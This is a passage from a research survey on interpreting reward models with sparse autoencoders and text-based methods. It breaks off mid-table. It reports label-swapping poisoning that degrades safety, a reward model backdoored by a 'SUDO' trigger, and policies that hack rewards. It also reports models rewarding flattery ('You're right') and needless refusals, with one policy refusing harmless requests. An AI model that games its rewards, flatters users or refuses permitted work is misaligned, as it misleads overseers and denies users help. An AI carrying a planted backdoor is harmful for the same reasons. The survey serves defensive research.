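Riggs also found repetition split across features, including one for repeated text and one for the punctuation that follows it. These two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, so a search for near-identical features could easily have missed the second. Over five questions with four paraphrases each, ablating both features had a large effect on exact repeats, a small one on paraphrases and none on unrelated responses. Again, some of the penalty for repetition remained, even after Riggs ablated the next few features as well.

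Four of the features that raised the score responded to an exchange of thanks: one to "Thank you!", two to parts of the reply "No problem!" and one to the punctuation after "thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. When the answer was worded "The capital of France is Paris", ablating the four features returned the score to what it was without the added text. When it was worded "France's capital is Paris", ablating them removed much but not all of the gain.

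Three more features responded to phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected". A response could score much higher by telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. The effect also appeared with questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Here too, ablation lowered the score but did not remove the whole advantage.

The features affected the scores, but in nearly every test they accounted for only part of the change. Feature splitting probably explains some of the rest. Riggs also failed to raise scores using features for film titles and famous names, and later suspected that these features belonged to a broader group for items in a list. The SAEs at the later, less interpretable layers also reconstructed the activations less well. Brinkmann had trained them on the preference model itself, so the mismatch that Sun and colleagues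 describe can't be the reason. Riggs suggested that late activations may not be sums of a few features.

Using only the 2,000 most extreme pairs also limits the findings. A feature with a moderate effect on most responses could matter more in training than one with a large effect on a few, but it would be less likely to appear. Riggs mentions that many other features looked sensible, such as those for grammar and staying on topic.

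A reader who commented on the post counted phrases in the training data and found 940 pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected response, against 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The model's penalty for links therefore matches its training data, but the data give much less support for such a strong penalty for "I don't know". The same reader noted that Riggs's test responses were unlike ordinary ones, so the model may score ordinary responses less crudely. Riggs agreed that this probably applied to the thanks, since the assistant in the training data never seemed to use such a phrase.

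Another reader asked whether looking at high-scoring responses would have revealed the same preferences. The experiment did not test this. Riggs replied that features also help isolate an effect. Someone who shortens a response may also remove its final full stop, and the features would show both changes.

### Safety features and poisoned data

Shi and colleagues asked whether features could show which training examples teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, then trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through each network. SAE training used general web text first, then the last token of each sentence in the safety data. They ranked the features by the difference in activation described above, had GPT-4o rate the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and kept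 32 with the highest rating. These included features for privacy, refusing to help with crimes, insults and hacking.

Some of GPT-4o's feature descriptions look doubtful. It described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harm or discrimination, but that feature is more active in the chosen, supposedly safer responses. Another feature is described as avoiding harm but is more active in rejected responses. One of its example pairs contains a refusal to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, so the feature may respond to needless caution. GPT-4o's relevance ratings matched those of human raters for more than 80% of 500 random features, but a feature can be relevant to safety and still have the wrong description.

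Shi and colleagues then scored each response by adding up the activations of the "safe" features, subtracting those of the "unsafe" ones, and dividing by the length of the response. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A high result means the pair strongly favours safe behaviour. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels of the highest-ranked pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after they swapped 5% of the labels.

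| How the pairs were picked | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward model's score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping the labels of pairs picked by safety features lowered the model's accuracy only on safety, whereas picking pairs by score gap lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat even more than on safety. On the smaller model, swapping 0.5% of the labels, with pairs picked by safety features, cut safety accuracy to 83.1%. When GPT-4o-mini rated the pairs directly, without features, swapping 5% left safety accuracy at 91.9%.

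Shi and colleagues also tried to improve the data by removing the lowest-ranked pairs. Removing 4% worked best, raising safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. This is much weaker evidence than the poisoning test. Removing random pairs from the smaller model's data produced accuracies from 91.2% to 93.0%, so a difference of one or two points could be partly luck.

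Features from late layers worked fairly well here. On the smaller model, features from layer 16 were less effective than those from layer 12 when 0.5% of the labels were swapped, but more effective when 5% were swapped, reducing safety accuracy to 63.4%.

The poisoning test shows that the features can be used to find training pairs that matter for safety. There is little evidence on whether the original reward model uses those features to compute its score. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one feature, for refusing and discouraging harm, by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by 1.04 on average in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The small change in the chat pairs is expected, because the feature's activation is almost always zero in ordinary chat and multiplying it then has no effect. They did not report the same test for a random feature.

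### Features that shift when a preference flips

A small change in wording may reverse a reward model's preference between two answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looks for features behind such reversals. The researchers made three kinds of changes to answer pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly.

One was paraphrasing, in which they found the words that most affected the score, had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. With a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, this flipped 41% of the pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They also added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, which flipped 36%, though a warning arguably changes the meaning. Finally, they used a reward model that other researchers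 had deliberately corrupted during training. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences.

The researchers trained a Gated SAE on each reward model and averaged every feature over the tokens of a response. They then trained a small classifier to recognize altered pairs from the difference between the two responses' averages. For paraphrases on the Skywork model, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with SAE features, but only 50.9% of the time, about chance, with averages of the raw activations.

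The SAE may have succeeded without finding the right features, because it applies ReLU to each token before averaging, which alone preserves information that raw averages lose. Suppose an entry is 3 at one token and −3 at the next in one response, and zero at both in another. The raw averages are both zero, but after ReLU they are 1.5 and 0. The study's other baselines, a linear probe and PCA, also miss this difference. Some of the success also depended on GPT-4o's style of rewriting. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, the SAE-based classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%.

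As a better test, the researchers suppressed the 200 features whose activation rose most in altered responses and counted how many preferences became correct again. They repeated this with 200 random features. On the corrupted model, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of the preferences that "SUDO" had reversed, while suppressing random ones restored 14.1%. For the added warnings and endorsements, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%. For paraphrases they were 35.4% and 34.8%, so the choice of features made almost no difference.

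The paper's explanation is that paraphrasing spreads small changes over many features. The way the researchers made the paraphrases may also contribute. They stopped rewriting as soon as the preference flipped, which left the two scores nearly equal, so almost any disturbance could flip some pairs back. Without the comparison to random features, a 35% recovery would have looked like evidence for the selected features.

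Suppressing 200 features also caused mistakes on 4% to 18% of the unaltered pairs that the corrupted model had ranked correctly. In a Skywork model built on Qwen3, it cut accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.0% to about 60%. Another method leaves the activations unchanged and learns a correction to the score from all the features. On the corrupted model, this method restored 92.0% of the preferences that warnings and endorsements had reversed, but only 26.6% of those that paraphrases had reversed.

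### Complete answers and good reasoning

Features that separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses may reflect some simpler difference between the two groups. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They ran these through Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the layer 22 activations, hoping to find features for good reasoning.

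With all the features, the two groups overlapped almost completely, with a silhouette score of 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that each separated the groups on their own and used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The silhouette score rose to 0.79, which normally indicates two very distinct clusters, but a high score was expected here because they had selected the features for separating these same responses. An SAE trained on general text gave only 0.02, even after they picked the 50 features that differed most between the groups.

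There was a simpler explanation in the text of the responses. 99% of the high-reward responses put a final answer in a box, as the format required, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. All the high-reward responses closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward responses were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453.

Nagilla and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well such cues separate the groups. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward response above a random low-reward one, so chance is 0.5. A classifier given only the length, the box and the closed section reached 0.70, and one given word and phrase counts reached about 0.83. The researchers conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

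That may go too far. The estimate of 0.70 is uncertain by ±0.20, and removing digits and answer formatting from the text hardly affected the word-based classifier. The groups must therefore differ in other ways too, perhaps in topic or in the reasoning itself. But the experiment doesn't justify calling any of the features a reasoning feature.

The same mistake is possible with a reward model, since chosen and rejected responses also differ in many ways at once. A classifier that uses only length, formatting and common words is an easy check on any feature ranking. Sun and colleagues avoided most of the problem by having a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. Any feature that differs between the two versions must respond to the formatting or to something that follows from it. More than half of the 100 features that differed most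 reliably were in layers 1 to 3. However, a researcher has to suspect formatting already to make such pairs.

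## Reward models whose scores are sums of readable parts

A developer can also build a reward model that computes its score from sparse features in the first place. Nobody then has to estimate afterwards how much each feature contributed, because the score is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is a weight that the model learned from preference data.

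In an invented example, a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the response activates three features:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Safety warning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeats the question | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total score | | | 1.1 |

Suppose another response has the same warning and repetition but gives its instructions in a paragraph. It scores −0.1, and the numbered steps account for the whole 1.2 gap between the two responses. A developer who thinks this gap is too large can halve the weight on numbered steps to 0.2. The first response's score then falls to 0.5, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers it falls from 77% to 65%.

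### Three designs

Zhang and colleagues call their version SARM. They train a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. The SAE receives only the activations at the last token of each sentence, because they want features that describe whole passages rather than single words. They then discard the decoder and all later layers of the language model, and attach the scalar head to the features. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.

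SARM's sum is exact because its head takes only the SAE's features as input, so anything the SAE misses can't affect the score. An SAE added to a finished reward model, by contrast, leaves a reconstruction error. Preference training still adjusts the layers below SARM's SAE, which may change what a feature responds to, so Zhang and colleagues name the features only once this training is finished.

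Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged and use SAEs that other researchers had already trained. They look for features that are active more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. A feature that is active in 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones gets a separation score of 0.4. They keep the top 128 features of each kind and measure how far a response's activations h point along each feature's direction:

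p_i = h · d_i

A small neural network turns these 256 projections into a score. SparseRM is less readable than SARM because this network has a hidden layer, so the score is not a simple sum and the effect of one projection can depend on the others. The inputs have names, but a projection can also be large when its feature is off.

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) has no separate SAE. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, train its 1,024 features, which they call factors, together with the rest of the reward model:

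r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K, where every θ_k ≥ 0 and every Φ_k ≥ 0

θ_k measures how strongly factor k is present in the response, and Φ_k is a weight that all responses share. The model is Bayesian because it treats both as uncertain. It computes a probability distribution for each and draws values from these distributions during training. As with InfoRM, the loss includes KL terms that penalize distributions for differing from a fixed one. Here the fixed distribution favours small values, which pushes unneeded factors and weights toward zero. Since no weight can be negative, no factor can lower a score. The model can only give a rude response a low score by giving it less of the factors that earn points.

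Developers can also choose the parts in advance. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) have people label concepts and train the reward model to predict its score from them. They also give a method for choosing which labels would be most informative. This approach has the same advantage and drawback as the reserved features in *BiasReducer*.

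### What an itemized score proves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by changing one weight. They picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. The scores of good responses to safety prompts clearly rose, and the scores of all other responses hardly changed.

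This result is less informative than it looks. As in Shi and colleagues' similar test, scores can't change where the feature is off. The "other" group also combined bad responses to safety prompts with every response to ordinary prompts, so a rise in the bad responses' scores might not have been visible in such a large group. Such a rise would matter because SARM's preference for safe responses depends on the gap between the scores of good and bad ones.

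The sum also doesn't show that the features are named correctly. GPT-4o named one of SARM's positively weighted features "Ethical considerations". Its examples include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. A policy might therefore raise its "Ethical considerations" score by ending every response with that line. A feature labelled "Derogatory and offensive" also activates on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. The examples for "Calculations and programming" and "General advice" include the same sentence about reusable code.

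Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 name BNRM's factors from the responses with the highest activations. The top example for factor 343 is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its activation is 0.97 and the factor's weight is 0.0302, so the refusal adds about 0.029 to the score. GPT-5 called the factor "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply", but another table in the paper lists it under safety refusals and polite alternative suggestions. The factor may respond to refusals whether or not they make sense. If so, the itemized score exposes a flaw, since BNRM rewards needless refusals in the same way as justified ones. A reader who saw only the label about safety refusals and polite alternatives would probably miss this flaw.

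The factors may also depend on the training run. Duan and colleagues argue that BNRM's factors are unique apart from their order and scale. They compared the main model with two repeat runs, one run with a different base model and one with different data. When they sorted the factors into seven groups by meaning, only four groups appeared in all five models. In one repeat run, they list factor 823 under both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them.

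Even if every part is named perfectly, an itemized score does not predict how an edit to the response will change the score. In the ordinary reward models Nadaf tested, the parts that contributed most to the score were not reliably the ones with the largest effects. SARM avoids part of this problem because no later layers can cancel or amplify a feature. But adding numbered steps to a response may change dozens of features at once, including some with names unrelated to steps.

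### Whether readability costs accuracy

The table compares each design with an ordinary reward model. The numbers are benchmark scores, in percent.

| Readable model | Preference data | Test | Ordinary | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from Llama 3 8B | 80,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| SparseRM, on Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 pairs | Safety | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| SparseRM, on Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 pairs | Red-teaming | 90.3 | 90.2 |
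| SparseRM, on Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 pairs | Truthfulness | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| BNRM, on Gemma 2B | 40,000 pairs | RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| BNRM, on Gemma 2B | 400,000 pairs | RewardBench | 68.2 | 73.2 |
| BNRM, from a Skywork 8B model | Skywork's pairs | RewardBench | 93.1 | 93.6 |

Making reward models readable does not seem to lower their scores much, but some of the comparisons are unfair. Zhang and colleagues compared SARM with an ordinary Skywork reward model that another group trained, and took the Skywork model's score from a public leaderboard. They did not report how an ordinary head would score on the same half of the network. Much of SARM's lead comes from one of six categories, prompts with several equally correct answers, like the Wimbledon question. Without that category, the lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.7. SARM does worse than the Skywork model on safety, at 91.3% against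 94.2%.

The pretrained features appear to help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The number of active features made little difference in a smaller SARM, which scored 62.0 with 48 and 62.9 with 240, so a much shorter list of features would be almost as accurate.

SparseRM gives the best evidence on how much accuracy is lost by making scores readable, because Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary head on activations from the same layer. SparseRM's projections onto feature directions matched that head's accuracy almost exactly. Using the feature activations themselves, which are easier to interpret, lowered accuracy by about two points on each task, to 92.4% on safety, 88.4% on red-teaming and 91.4% on truthfulness. Projections onto random directions did about as well as the feature activations,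 at 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, so most of SparseRM's accuracy doesn't depend on having found the right features.

BNRM's large gains on Gemma 2B may come partly from its learning rate, which Duan and colleagues set five times higher than for the ordinary models. On the already strong Skywork model, BNRM gained only half a point.

### Whether these models resist reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against SARM, and Liu and colleagues used SparseRM only to filter training data. A policy wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and SparseRM discarded the pair if the "incorrect" answer scored higher. The policy then learned from the remaining pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without using a score. After up to five rounds, the policy based on Gemma 2 9B reached 79.9% on the safety test, compared with 78.7% when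 the ordinary head did the filtering and 78.1% with no filter. The 1.2-point gap between the two filters could easily be chance on a test of about 1,000 pairs. The policy had little opportunity to exploit SparseRM because it was never trained to raise the scores SparseRM gave it.

Duan and colleagues tested BNRM more directly on a set of comparisons in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for BNRM, so BNRM's scores depend less on length. But BNRM still usually gave the worse response the higher score. Its accuracy was about 36%, up from 33.6% but below the 50% expected from guessing.

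They also used best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and had a larger reward model judge the winners. On Gemma 2 2B, the judge gave the highest scores to the responses BNRM picked and the lowest to those the ordinary model picked, even though the ordinary model's own scores kept rising with N. This suggests that BNRM is harder to exploit, but the judge was trained on the same preference dataset as both models and may share some of their biases.

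The reinforcement learning results are weaker than they appear. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies against BNRM and report that the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 75.0 for one and from 55.7 to 62.3 for the other. But the averages they give for the untrained policies don't match their own individual benchmark scores. The table shows the recalculated averages, and its middle column is apparently for policies trained against the ordinary Skywork model.

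| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary reward model | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

BNRM therefore has no advantage on the second policy. On the first policy, nearly all of its lead comes from a trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6 to 72.0, and a reading test, where the score rose from 66.5 to 83.3. Without those two tests, the gain over the untrained policy is 0.6 points. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a policy that much trivia, so the policy may mainly have learned to give answers in a form the test accepts.

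GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy's responses after training in 50% of comparisons and its earlier responses in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the untrained one 31%. Training against BNRM seems to have improved the responses, but these comparisons don't include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model.

There is stronger evidence that itemized scores can help repair a policy after it has learned to hack. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collect responses from before and after the policy's original training, and train a new reward model to tell them apart. The new model's score estimates what the original training rewarded. They then split this score into features with an SAE, which is trained with an extra penalty for reconstruction errors that change the score. Finally, they flag features that contribute unusually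 much to the scores of known examples of hacking, and train the policy again with a penalty on those contributions.

In a synthetic test with a known "true" reward, this reduced the gap between the proxy score and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41, while the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. Ignoring the flagged features instead of penalizing them reduced the gap to 0.62. InfoRM, the reward model with a compressed middle, had a gap of 1.08. In a separate test of excessive caution, the policy went from refusing 23.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.2%, and it still refused about as many harmful ones. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it can only be used on hacks that someone has already noticed.

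## Finding categories from text and preference labels alone

If the people who labelled a reward model's training data consistently favoured some property, a researcher may be able to find it from the responses and labels alone. This is the main alternative to reading the model's activations. It takes less compute and doesn't require access to the reward model's weights.

### How WIMHF works

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the most developed method of this kind, which they call WIMHF. It starts with an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The one they used is a small OpenAI model whose vectors have 1,536 entries. They embed both responses in a pair and subtract one vector from the other:

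e_Δ = e_A − e_B

The SAE is trained on the differences between the two responses in each pair, so whatever they share, such as the topic, mostly cancels out. It has only 32 features, of which four on average are active for a pair. Larger SAEs, with up to 128 features, had a higher proportion of redundant or poorly described features and didn't predict people's choices any better.

Feature values can be negative, unlike those of an ordinary SAE. A value of 2 for "uses emojis" means response A uses more emojis, −2 means B does, and zero means the responses don't differ in emoji use. With ReLU, the −2 would become zero, and the SAE would need a second emoji feature for pairs in which B uses more.

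To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values and describes how the responses differ. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better, with 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues drop features whose fidelity is not statistically significant, which leaves 19.6 of the 32 on average. When they used PCA instead of an SAE, only 4.9 were left. The average fidelity with the SAE was only 0.33, and with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to be significant, so many of the names describe their features only roughly.

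The last step uses the preference labels. For each feature, a regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit for length alone. If β is positive, people tended to choose the response with more of the property. The results are easier to read as a change in win rate, which is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the property, minus its chance when B has more. Movva and colleagues swapped A and B at random, so a change of −31 points means that the response with more of the property wins about 34.5% of the time and the other one 65.5%, if they are equally long.

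This is still only an association. Responses with headings and lists may also come from better chatbots, and the regression doesn't control for that. Movva and colleagues point out that a property doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it.

### What a dataset can measure

If the two responses in each pair always express the same values, whether secular or traditional, the labels can't show which values people prefer. Movva and colleagues call the properties that differ within pairs a dataset's *measurable* preferences, and those that also predict the labels its *expressed* preferences. Finding the measurable preferences requires only the embeddings, the SAE and the names, so developers can check for missing variation before paying anyone to label the data.

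People received the same instruction to start conversations about values in both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, but the responses vary in different ways. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment's come from one model that was asked for four answers with "diverse values", and they differ more in content, such as whether they bring up social justice or recommend luxury options. A reward model trained on PRISM would therefore get little information about whether people want luxury recommendations, though it might still have a preference left over from its original language model.

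### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to PRISM, Community Alignment and five other datasets. The other five were votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses; Reddit comments ranked by upvotes; PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety; and the preference data for the open model Tulu 3. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

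The table compares how well different models predict people's choices, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The reward models are built on Llama 3.2 3B. The last column is the features' improvement over chance divided by the reward model's.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | SAE features | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
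| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for so few features, but the result for HH-RLHF is poor. Most of the loss on that dataset occurs before the SAE, since even the full embeddings get only about half of the reward model's gain. One reason is that the embeddings include only the responses, not the prompt. Letting the prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but most of the gap remains.

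The features also partly match the reasons people gave for their choices. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations, and GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one feature active for the response pair, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features.

### Unwanted preferences

On LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, at −31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response usually refused and the other wrote something toxic or sexual, and people nearly always voted for the second. Avoiding sexual content had an effect of −14 points, and using headings, lists and bold text had an effect of +19.

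On HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. The annotators may have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn from these labels that admitting uncertainty is always bad.

A feature's name can be misleading, as an example from Community Alignment shows. Responses that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such pairs might also give lower scores to responses that emphasize sustainability when the user asks about it.

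The datasets also contradict one another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several preference datasets, and the resulting reward model may learn a mixture of these preferences that nobody chose.

### Relabelling and personalization

Because each feature has a value for every pair, developers can find the pairs responsible for an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, making the refusals the preferred responses, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the other parts did not change significantly. This is a large improvement for 1,000 labels, but the new model's safety accuracy is still far below the 91.3%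 and 94.2% that SARM and the Skywork model reached.

The same swap changed LMArena's chatbot ranking, which is based on these votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points.

WIMHF can also show where people disagree. Community Alignment records which annotator gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate β for each annotator. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Its average β was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only this weight for each person, based on up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other choices by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but a developer can see exactly what has been personalized and exclude political preferences.

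### Asking a language model for principles

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with another method that uses only text. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. An embedding model groups similar principles, and the method keeps one from each group. The language model then applies these principles to the data, and the ones that best predict people's choices form a "constitution".

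Movva and colleagues compared each method's top ten features on five datasets. In separate regressions for each method, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown, and tended to be general, such as answering with "creativity and clarity". But on PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had eight significant features, and when a single regression included all 20, eight principles and only four WIMHF features remained significant. The comparison may also favour WIMHF because its features have exact numerical values, while a language model has to judge which response fits each principle.

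Even a good list of principles doesn't determine which response should win when the principles conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave the same principles to a language model acting as judge and to a simple majority vote in which each principle counts once. The two picked the same response only 73% of the time. Different language models also agreed on which response a principle favours in only 73% of votes, compared with 81% agreement within a single model. WIMHF's regression deals with conflicts by giving each feature a weight, but its feature names can still be interpreted in different ways.

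### Patterns that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids ambiguous names by defining each property as a short computer program. A language model reads example texts without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "more than 300 words", each with a program that returns yes or no. Another model checks the programs, and the researchers remove duplicates and run the rest on every text. They keep a pattern only if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

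This procedure was designed for text classifiers, but it also found patterns in RewardBench 2 involving length, formatting and refusal phrases, without the language model being told to look for them. In Focus, one of the benchmark's six parts, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected. Their odds of rejection were 6.39 times those of shorter responses, which implies that about 42% of the shorter ones were rejected. Responses with more than three bullet points or the phrase "In summary," also tended to be rejected. In the safety part, 89% of responses with apologetic words such as "sorry" were the correct choice, compared with about 24% of the others. In the maths part, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" tended to be the correct choice.

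Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but they found them in the benchmark's answer key and did not test a reward model. In Focus, the patterns run opposite to the usual bias, so a reward model that favours long, formatted answers would often be wrong there. The results do show that a reward model could score well on parts of RewardBench 2 for superficial reasons, such as penalizing length in Focus or rewarding apologies in safety. The relabelling experiment is ambiguous for a similar reason. After 1,000 extra wins for refusals, the new reward model may have become better at recognizing unsafe content, or it may just have learned to score refusals higher.

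Some patterns are about a single topic. In Ties, the part with several correct answers per question, the names of the Hogwarts houses in Harry Potter were associated with the correct choice, probably because they answer one of the questions. In the part that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. The patterns have to be simple enough to write as code, which rules out most forms of flattery and confident tone.

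### Is reading examples enough?

A reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* doubted that anyone needs SAE features to find a reward model's biases. A researcher can instead read high-scoring responses, notice that many are long or contain thanks, then lengthen another response or add thanks to it and see whether its score rises. According to the reader, people at AI labs already work this way and have found strong biases, such as a preference for long answers.

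Riggs expected little from the current method for finding biases without a prior hypothesis, because it had missed some of the features that matter. But Riggs argued that features show what else an edit changed. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a response also makes it longer and adds an exclamation mark. Either change could raise the score, and the features for length or punctuation should show it.

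This is a good use for features, but they are checking a hypothesis that came from reading. The check is also incomplete, because ablating the known features rarely removed the whole change in score. A researcher could instead add a different sentence with the same length and punctuation. This needs no SAE, but it controls only for differences the researcher has thought of.

Language models can now do much of the reading. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to propose possible biases in plain language and refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a widely used open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) goes further by training a language model to write such explanations, using feedback from the reward model.

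*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scores every possible one-token response to a prompt, so there is no need to choose examples. Across ten open reward models, frequent tokens scored too high, and small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects on the scores. Real responses are much longer than one token, however, and Movva and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to ordinary prompts.

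### What each approach can miss

WIMHF and UNMASK describe the data, but a model may not learn everything in it. Ravuru and Srivastava found direct evidence of this in text classifiers. They identified ten patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then edited the texts and confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of the patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on only six. One pattern multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by ten, but neither model used it. Christian and colleagues likewise found large differences between reward models with similar training objectives.

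Using the reward model's own choices as labels would partly solve this. WIMHF's regression works the same way if y records which response the reward model scored higher, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's method also uses the reward model's behaviour. But neither method shows how the model computes the score, so a researcher may not notice that two preferences that look separate depend on the same internal feature, or that one preference is the sum of several.

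Activation methods have the opposite problem, since many of the features that an SAE finds in a reward model may never affect the score.

There seems to be no published comparison of the two approaches on the same reward model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAE features with a language model that reads the texts, but for finding differences between sets of documents, such as two chatbots' outputs. A rough comparison is possible because Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model was trained on HH-RLHF, one of WIMHF's datasets.

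| Property of the response | Effect on the preference model's score | Change in win rate in WIMHF |
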